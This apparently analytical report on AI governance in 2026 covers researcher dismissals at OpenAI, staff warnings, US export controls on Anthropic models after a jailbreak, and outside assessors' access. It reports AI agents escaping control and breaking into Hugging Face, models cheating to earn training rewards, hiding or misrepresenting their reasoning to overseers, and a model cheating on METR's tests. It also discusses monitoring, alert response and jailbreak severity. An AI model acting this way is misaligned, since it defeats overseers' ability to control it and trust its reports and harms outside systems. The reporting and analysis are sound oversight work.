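On 1 September the news site *The Information* reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff questioned several employees and examined some of their phones. About a week later, the company dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

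Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI let investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni was trying to get AI companies to promise not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

OpenAI said that it had dismissed the three researchers for breaking clear policies on handling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns or speaking out. It said the work requires "a high degree of trust" (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI didn't link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. A spokeswoman added that the company hadn't approved the messaging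 app Signal, which the researchers had used, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied that they were the source of the article, which they said had damaged their work. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, and the letter says that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation while he did it. Balesni said that he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang said that OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She said that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes.

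Some of the contradictions may be smaller than they look. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished *Wall Street Journal* investigation, quotes Korbak as saying that OpenAI objected to his contact with a third party "through unsanctioned channels". The company could, without contradiction, object to Signal but not to METR. Wang's case is harder to reconcile. She says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing the executive's email, but the spokeswoman said the access itself wasn't a problem.

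Balesni says investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, of passing on the leak. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to *The Information*. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from the proposal he shared.

Outsiders can't determine who is right without seeing the policies in force at the time, the evidence from the investigation and the messages. Some of the messages no longer exist because the researchers had set them to disappear, which Korbak calls a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Neither the researchers nor OpenAI can use those messages to show whether the researchers did anything wrong. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled.

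The two sides disagree about whether anyone passed on secrets, and about who could approve contact with outsiders and how. They seem closer on the underlying risk. OpenAI's research leaders say they agree that companies need to keep models' reasoning readable, and that this requires an industry-wide commitment.

Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three employees, it said so little about why that others will probably avoid many conversations that are allowed. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. He has an interest in saying this, but it would be a natural reaction. OpenAI may have good reasons for withholding details, such as protecting its secrets or the privacy of the people involved. It could still publish clear rules on working with outsiders, as requested in the letter, without discussing the three cases.

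Some critics leave before a dispute gets that far. David Robinson explained his resignation from OpenAI in an essay. An employee who resigns can speak more freely but loses access to new information, so the criticism soon goes out of date.

### The staff warnings of November

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, some of them think researchers can solve the problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether.

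The sources gave two technical reasons. More capable models get better at cheating to earn rewards in training, even by getting around safety restrictions. Some models also hide their reasoning or write misleading explanations to satisfy the people watching them. OpenAI's findings about GPT-6.2 Astra partly support the second point. Employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes that the report contained no reply from executives to that charge.

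Both companies replied to the rest. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it was willing to hold a model back even if doing so had downsides, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to strengthen security. It also said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

Axios described a proposal to stop releasing the most advanced models and use them only inside the companies. Anthropic's last point is a good answer to it. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model. Keeping such models in-house would prevent outsiders from misusing them but wouldn't stop the models from escaping.

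The two dozen sources are anonymous and make up a small share of the staff at companies that employ thousands, so readers can't tell how common their views are or how much each person had seen. But senior staff are worried too. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) recalls that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July asking the American government to help create ways to control the pace of AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wanted the ability to pause development if necessary, but didn't ask for a pause. Employees and executives may therefore agree that the models are dangerous but disagree about how much danger justifies stopping.

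### What would have happened otherwise?

The July alert almost certainly limited the damage. By 19 July the agents controlled a group of OpenAI's research machines and had shown no sign of stopping on their own. But Hugging Face had also noticed the intrusion by then and might eventually have traced it to OpenAI.

OpenAI can partly test what its other safeguards would have done, because it has records of the agents' reasoning and actions. It ran its current monitoring system on those records and concluded that the system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. It also concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. This is better evidence than most institutions have after a failure. NASA, for example, could only estimate whether a rescue of Columbia's crew would have worked.

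Still, OpenAI ran the tests itself and already knew what the agents had done. It had also used the investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so they may do less well against new kinds. An alert also only helps if somebody acts on it. If monitors caught 95% of dangerous incidents and staff responded in time to half of the alerts, OpenAI would stop about 48% of the incidents (0.95 × 0.5). In May, people noticed the agents, but the training continued. In September, the alert came quickly, but the automatic shutdown failed. OpenAI would gain more from improving its response to alerts than from slightly improving monitors that are already good.

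No comparable test exists for the models that companies held back, because nobody knows what the public would have done with GPT-6.1 Astra or Mythos Preview. If an early release had only a small chance of causing a disaster, waiting most likely prevented no disaster and lost the companies revenue, but it could still have been the right decision. Rivals also kept working, so a delay at one company may have given everyone less extra time than it seems.

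It is also hard to tell how much of the caution came from procedure and how much from the people in charge. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, can formally approve a release and a board committee can block one, but the company did not say in its posts about the August pause who ordered it. The procedure made a difference if a committee insisted on the pause over an executive's objections, but it may have made none if Altman would have paused anyway.

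| Decision or event | Who had the key facts | Known disagreement | Trigger | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic and the organisations it chose | Not known | Judgement outside the written rules | Defenders got access before the public |
| OpenAI's agents escape, May to July | An internal team, but not the leaders handling the July incident | Over facts: staff misjudged the warning signs | Security alert on 19 July finally stopped the tests | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
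| OpenAI slows work on Astra, 7 August | OpenAI | Not known | Framework threshold | OpenAI released Astra with extra safeguards |
| OpenAI pauses training, August | OpenAI | Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary | Incident, plus judgement about newer models | Monitoring improved, but another agent escaped in September |
| Anthropic pauses training environments and outside cyber tests, August | Anthropic | Not known | Probably incidents | Not known |
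| OpenAI pauses training again, 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI, whose monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes | Not known | Incident | Training resumed without internet access |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI | Not known | Judgement about the model's behaviour | GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November with mixed test results |
| OpenAI dismisses three researchers, about 1 October | OpenAI and the researchers, each with part of the evidence | Over facts and authority | Leak investigation | Colleagues are afraid to speak, according to the researchers |

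## How did the US government decide to stop two AI models in June 2026?

AI companies themselves made most of the year's decisions to pause or hold back models, but in June 2026 the American government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The controls came three days after the models' release, and Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone. President Trump had signed an order on how the government should review such models only ten days earlier, and the agencies hadn't yet set up the reviews.

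### The order of 2 June

The debate about the order began with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April because it was so good at finding software flaws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent feared attacks on the financial system. E&E News reports, mostly from unnamed officials, that he thought National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was responding too slowly, and that the two disagreed about who was responsible for what.

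Trump was due to sign a first version on 21 May. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a draft the White House had shown to companies called on developers to submit certain frontier models for review at least 90 days before release. Trump postponed the signing hours before it was due, telling reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it".

David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI until March, had called him that day to object. Semafor's unnamed sources say that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also lobbied against the order and had allies on the National Economic Council and the vice-president's staff. Anthropic and OpenAI had both favoured voluntary vetting, according to Fortune (2026). The opponents seem to have objected mainly to government interference, but some also doubted the danger. One unnamed source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) called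 the order unnecessary and "just something doomers wanted".

The final order Trump signed, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has a shorter review period. Developers may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. They may also ask whether a model will count as a "covered frontier model" while they are still developing it. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence.

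### A threshold the developer can't see

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret American networks, decides what counts as a covered frontier model, but must first consult the National Cyber Director and other officials. The decision is based on a classified benchmark, a set of tests of how well a model can attack computer systems. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that this process gives the final say to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian regulator. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the European Union, by contrast, publishes the criteria it uses to classify AI systems by risk.

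There are good reasons to keep such a test secret. Publishing it would show foreign governments which kinds of attack worry the NSA, and would let developers train their models to do badly on it. But a developer that can't see the test can't run it in advance, plan a release around the result, or point out a faulty question. If it thinks the NSA has overrated its model, it has to dispute the rating without knowing what the model did.

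Developers could still learn something about the threshold from the verdicts. Suppose the benchmark gives a score from 0 to 100, and a developer can submit unlimited versions of a model but is told only whether each is covered. If it chose each version to score in the middle of the remaining range, it could narrow the threshold to a range of about three points after five submissions (100/2⁵). A real developer has few versions to submit and can't choose their scores, so it would learn much more slowly. The order allows officials to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so what developers learn also depends on how much the NSA is willing to tell them.

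The agencies had until 1 August to produce the benchmark, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). Unnamed officials later complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order. But Anthropic released its models a week after the signing, nearly two months before either the benchmark or the voluntary framework was due.

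### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong protections against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that would use it to defend their own systems.

It's unclear whether the government had approved the release. A person close to the company said the government had, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said only that the company had notified the government several times and that the government hadn't objected. That may not amount to approval, since an official who says nothing may think that objecting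 is somebody else's job.

That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got round its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Its unnamed sources say that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Bessent, and he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's best models.

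In Politico's slightly different account, relayed in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, an unnamed person said that Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback. Axios's sources add that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

On Friday 12 June, Bessent, Cairncross, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met to decide what to do. Officials say they then spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, and gave no details beyond citing a "national security threat". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke to senior officials three times and argued that they had misunderstood the problem.

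The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from both models unless Anthropic obtained a licence. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

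The government seems to have wanted the models taken offline. According to an unnamed American official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, had called Amodei at Trump's direction. After reading the letter, Amodei realised he would have to take the models offline and called back, and Lutnick told him that was the goal. If that account is right, Trump made the decision, and the rule about foreigners was the legal means of carrying it out.

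### The reasons and the replies

Officials gave several reasons for the controls, some of them only anonymously.

| Government's reason | Who gave it | Anthropic's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Users could get round Fable 5's safeguards and obtain dangerous help with hacking | Sacks, publicly, and unnamed officials | The technique found a few minor flaws that were already known, and other public models could find them too |
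| Military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models | Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw | The letter gave no specific details of the concern |
| A foreign organisation with Chinese ties had been using Mythos | The White House, and an unnamed person | Anthropic cut off a telecoms company when the government asked (unnamed source) |
| Amodei played down the jailbreak and refused to fix it | Sacks, publicly, and unnamed officials | Anthropic didn't refuse (unnamed source) |
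| Other models are less capable than Mythos, so they don't pose the same threat | An unnamed official | The technique didn't unlock any ability specific to Mythos |

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also objected to the standard. It distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which unlock a specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. No tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic wrote that probably no one can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied the same standard to every company.

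The government could reply that a narrow jailbreak found within three days is a sign of worse to come. How strong a sign it is depends on how often testers quickly find narrow jailbreaks in models with strong safeguards. Suppose officials had initially put the chance that Fable 5's safeguards were seriously weak at 20%, and that testers quickly find a narrow jailbreak 95% of the time when safeguards are weak. If they also find one 80% of the time when safeguards are strong, Amazon's discovery should have raised the chance of serious weakness only to about 23%. If they find one only 10% of the time, the discovery should have raised that chance to about 70%. Many security experts told Herrera and Nolan that all current models are open to some form of jailbreak, which suggests that the right figure is closer to 23%.

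The China argument is harder to assess, but it may have mattered more. According to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan describe, Anthropic gave the government a list in May of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, and the administration approved the list. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Some news reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. The *Post* also reported that the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

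Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* likewise reports, from a single unnamed source, that suspected Chinese access was part of the reason for the controls. If so, Anthropic and the government were partly arguing about different things on 12 June. Amodei could show that the jailbreak was minor, but that wouldn't reassure an official worried about who already had Mythos. Anthropic knew about the dispute over the telecoms company, but it may not have known how much weight the NSA gave that dispute, and it couldn't rebut intelligence it hadn't been shown.

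### Who had tested the models

Anthropic wrote that its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026) reports that after Amazon's warning, the White House asked the NSA to check the findings, and the agency concluded that users could remove the safeguards.

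Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a representative asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. The call could have prompted the decision even if an evaluation justified it. Officials had only about a day between Jassy's warning and their ultimatum, so any new tests must have been quick.

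CAISI's view isn't clear. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The unnamed official in Axios said CAISI and the NSA had rejected Anthropic's first changes as not good enough. Both accounts may be true, because safeguards can be strong overall and still fail against one technique. Anthropic also had an obvious reason to choose CAISI's most flattering words. Publishing CAISI's report, with any dangerous details removed, would make its view clear.

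Anthropic said it at first received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak and had to guess which report had led to the order. It shared the report it believed was the right one with Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company. She told Axios that Amazon's researchers had found flaws by asking the sort of questions people normally ask when defending a system. More than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

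Over the next two weeks Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and reported that many less capable ones could find the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models Anthropic tried could do that too. If the tests were fair, this is strong evidence that the reported technique gave attackers nothing new. It doesn't show what a cleverer technique might have got Fable 5 to do, since Fable 5 is much more capable than the other models.

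### An older quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic and the administration also had reasons to distrust each other. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded AI contracts to Anthropic and three competitors. Anthropic later insisted that the military not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. When talks over these terms failed in February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label it normally reserves for hostile foreign companies.

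Anthropic sued. In March a judge blocked the ban and found signs of illegal retaliation for the company's speech, but in April an appeals court sided with the military. Bessent and Wiles met Amodei that month. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) describes the meeting as an attempt to improve relations.

Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute had anything to do with the export controls. The best evidence for his claim is that officials also held up a rival's model. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. A week later, the wider release was still on hold. But OpenAI negotiated before its release and never had to shut down a model that people were already using.

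The quarrel probably made each side assume the worst about the other's behaviour. One person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had first responded that "this is not a real issue". Officials might have taken the same answer as a technical judgement if it had come from a company they trusted. Anthropic had also enlisted a security expert, but officials regarded that person as a "radical Democrat" and so were unlikely to be persuaded by their opinion.

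### How access returned

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington within two days. One unnamed source told Axios that Tom Brown, a co-founder, could go through the model's behaviour line by line with government specialists. Fortune (2026) reported that unnamed people had told Bloomberg that Amodei took a hands-off role in the talks, which reduced friction. But one of Axios's sources said he never stepped aside.

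On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day.

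Anthropic had by then trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests from programmers than before. Anthropic sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and write the same code as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report. The classifier therefore seems to have done little to stop people from getting the particular help that had alarmed the government, although it might stop them from adapting the technique to get more out of Fable 5.

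Besides a classifier, the government obtained promises from Anthropic of earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation. Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. With such a scale in June, the two sides could at least have identified which of these they disagreed about.

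A short shutdown can make sense even on weak evidence. If a serious attack would do 1,000 times as much harm as a day offline, a one-day shutdown is worthwhile when it has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing one. Officials who had just heard of the jailbreak could reasonably have thought the chance was higher. But they needed to repeat the calculation as evidence came in, and the finding that weaker models could do the same things should have lowered their estimate. The shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to fix their own security flaws, which may have made some attacks easier. No official has publicly identified an attack that the shutdown prevented, though such an attack would be hard to identify.

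### Was it legal?

The Commerce Department acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 by sending an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence. The department regularly sends such letters to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

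The main legal doubt is whether using a model counts as exporting it. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) raises the problem that the models stay in the United States while people abroad use them over the internet. Export control experts told Reuters that the rules don't cover remote access. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said the letter was "on very shaky legal ground" and might conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech, since courts have treated published code as speech. The government could argue that a foreign spy who can question a model gets much of the benefit of owning it. That is a good reason to regulate remote access, but it doesn't show that existing law already does.

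Four members of the House, from both parties, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether he had followed the legal requirements to consult other agencies and notify the public before controlling an emerging technology. They also asked whether the department had tested other companies' models by the same standard, and who would decide when to restore access. Kessler told the House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that an is-informed letter didn't require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, therefore had no formal chance to object.

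Senior officials from several agencies discussed the decision, but there was no formal review. A formal review would have produced a record of who objected and why. It would also have given someone the job of asking whether other models could do the same thing. Anthropic said it was telling officials that day that other models could.

### What became of the review process

Kessler told the committee that he expected more rules on releasing frontier models, and that the 2 June order was the framework for now. When a representative asked how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution. The order doesn't create a licence, but it leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. A company that skips the voluntary review now risks a letter like the one Anthropic received.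 One person familiar with the events told Axios that this was "a de-facto licensing regime".

Companies seem to have responded by cooperating more with the government. OpenAI accepted daily technical talks about GPT-5.6, although it complained that such reviews weren't sustainable. In August it told the administration about Astra's hacking abilities without waiting for an order. Early notice gives officials time to test a model before anyone depends on it, which would have avoided much of the trouble in June. But OpenAI couldn't see what Anthropic and the White House had discussed, so it couldn't learn from Anthropic's case what officials would accept.

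Anthropic wrote on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A classified threshold can't be fully transparent, but the government could still publish who decides, how long a review takes, and how a company can appeal. It could also let company employees with security clearances see the evidence against their model.

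### A government project with its own checks

Some people want the government to build the most powerful AI itself. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) examines what internal checks such a project would need, without arguing for or against it. She based her proposals on interviews with experts and on existing institutions.

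Technical staff would have to report on their models at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed any of a list of dangerous abilities. The threshold for a report would be well below the threshold for a pause, so leaders would have some warning. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

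Staff who disagreed with a decision could object through a dissent channel that required a resolution, and a representative could argue their case to keep them anonymous. Both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. A board of technical experts would have legal authority from Congress to approve or block the training of new models, making it stronger than OpenAI's advisory group. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe, so that the people managing the risk wouldn't also measure it. Another group would track rival countries' progress, which the Manhattan Project did poorly.

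Faster messages wouldn't have helped much in June, because Jassy's warning reached the Treasury Secretary the same day he raised it with the White House. The larger problem was that neither Anthropic, which knew how the safeguards worked, nor the NSA, which had suspicions about foreign users, had all the relevant information. A single project could bring people from both organizations together, but they might still be unable to share what they knew if its managers applied the need-to-know rule as strictly as Groves did at most of the Manhattan Project's sites.

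A government project would also lack some of the checks present in June. Anthropic published its objections on the night of the order, outside experts had examined Amazon's report by the next day, and members of Congress were asking questions within a week. Engineers on a secret project could turn only to the dissent channel and the board. The government would both build the model and judge whether it was safe, and the president who wanted it finished might well choose the board's members.

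## Can outside assessors and employees see and say enough to check a company?

An AI company holds most of the evidence about its own safety, so outsiders can check that safety only if the company gives them access or an employee speaks out. Assessors and employees need secret information to judge the company, but they usually have to sign agreements that limit what they can share. An assessor who insists on publishing everything will probably see very little, so learning a great deal may require agreeing to keep important findings secret.

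METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, acknowledged this problem in its June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR signed a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report's text. In return, OpenAI gave METR a version of the model without the usual restrictions, let it read the model's reasoning, and answered questions about risks.

The model cheated so often that METR's main test didn't work. The test estimates the longest task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and METR trusted neither figure. METR still concluded that the model hadn't reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, based partly on the long-term trend in AI and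 partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, which relied on some figures that METR had to take on trust from OpenAI.

METR explained in a footnote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check the text for secrets but not interfere with the conclusions. METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the report as robust formal oversight. The understanding held in June, when METR's conclusions were fairly reassuring and OpenAI had little reason to break it.

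OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers need written approval before they publish, and anything they discover by using an unreleased model counts as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says it reviews their work for confidentiality and factual accuracy and never makes payment depend on the results.

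Letting companies block reports can mislead the public even if every published report is honest. Suppose assessors examine 100 unreleased models and find serious problems in 20. If companies block half of the critical reports, the public sees 90 reports, ten of them critical, and concludes that 11% of models have serious problems instead of 20%. If assessors can announce that a company has blocked a report, readers will know that ten are missing and can guess that those were critical.

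### What METR could say about Anthropic

Some of METR's agreements give it the right to announce redactions, but others don't. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher into OpenAI to look for weaknesses in its monitoring of AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two nonprofits gave OpenAI a 61-page report but had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the nonprofits couldn't independently disclose what it had removed.

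Anthropic gave METR better terms for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that between 12 August and 29 October, METR had access to test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements of how training was going, and interviews with researchers. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

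METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this and to say which conclusions depended on the missing evidence, so readers know where the gaps are even though they can't check the reasoning.

METR had also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private figures for one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but most readers would have imagined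 a smaller number. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The difference could affect how Anthropic applies its own rules. METR's assessors agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed its early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). After reading these findings, their colleague Ajeya Cotra went further, saying that Anthropic appears to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

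Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining what drives the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster. That is a good reason to hide the causes, but a weaker one for the vague wording in August about the size of the acceleration, since Anthropic let METR publish an estimate of about 2 in November. A second assessor with the same access could check METR's reasoning without publishing any of the secrets.

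Anthropic has let METR publish unwelcome conclusions before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the same part of an earlier risk report and wrote that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR complained, for example, that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions.

### OpenAI's promise and its four agreements

In September, Anthropic promised to admit *embedded assessors*, outside evaluators who work inside an AI company with access to some of its internal material. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The table is based mainly on the terms Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI and the assessors.

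| Assessor | What it will examine | Duration | Access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with a team of six | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not known | Versions of the model from that run, and records of its training, tests and monitoring | Its findings |
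| Transluce, which tests how AI models behave | Whether OpenAI's tests of model behaviour are good enough | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models, OpenAI's tests and results, safety case documents and some researchers | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models | What happens inside models during training, to help find and fix faults | Not known | Training runs, which its researchers analyse with their own software | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

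OpenAI can remove confidential information from what the assessors publish, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Under the terms for Apollo, which are the most detailed of those published, OpenAI can redact the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its findings and which questions it couldn't assess.

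Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo's access covers only models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. The company can withhold information for security, to protect its intellectual property, or because sharing it would be technically difficult. These grounds are broad enough to cover most of what an assessor might ask for, so how much Apollo can see depends largely on how OpenAI uses them.

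The rules on talking to staff are stricter. OpenAI chooses which employees may speak freely to Apollo. If anyone else approaches the assessors, OpenAI must be involved before they have a substantive conversation, WXPR reports. So those employees couldn't discuss a concern with Apollo without the company knowing. Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

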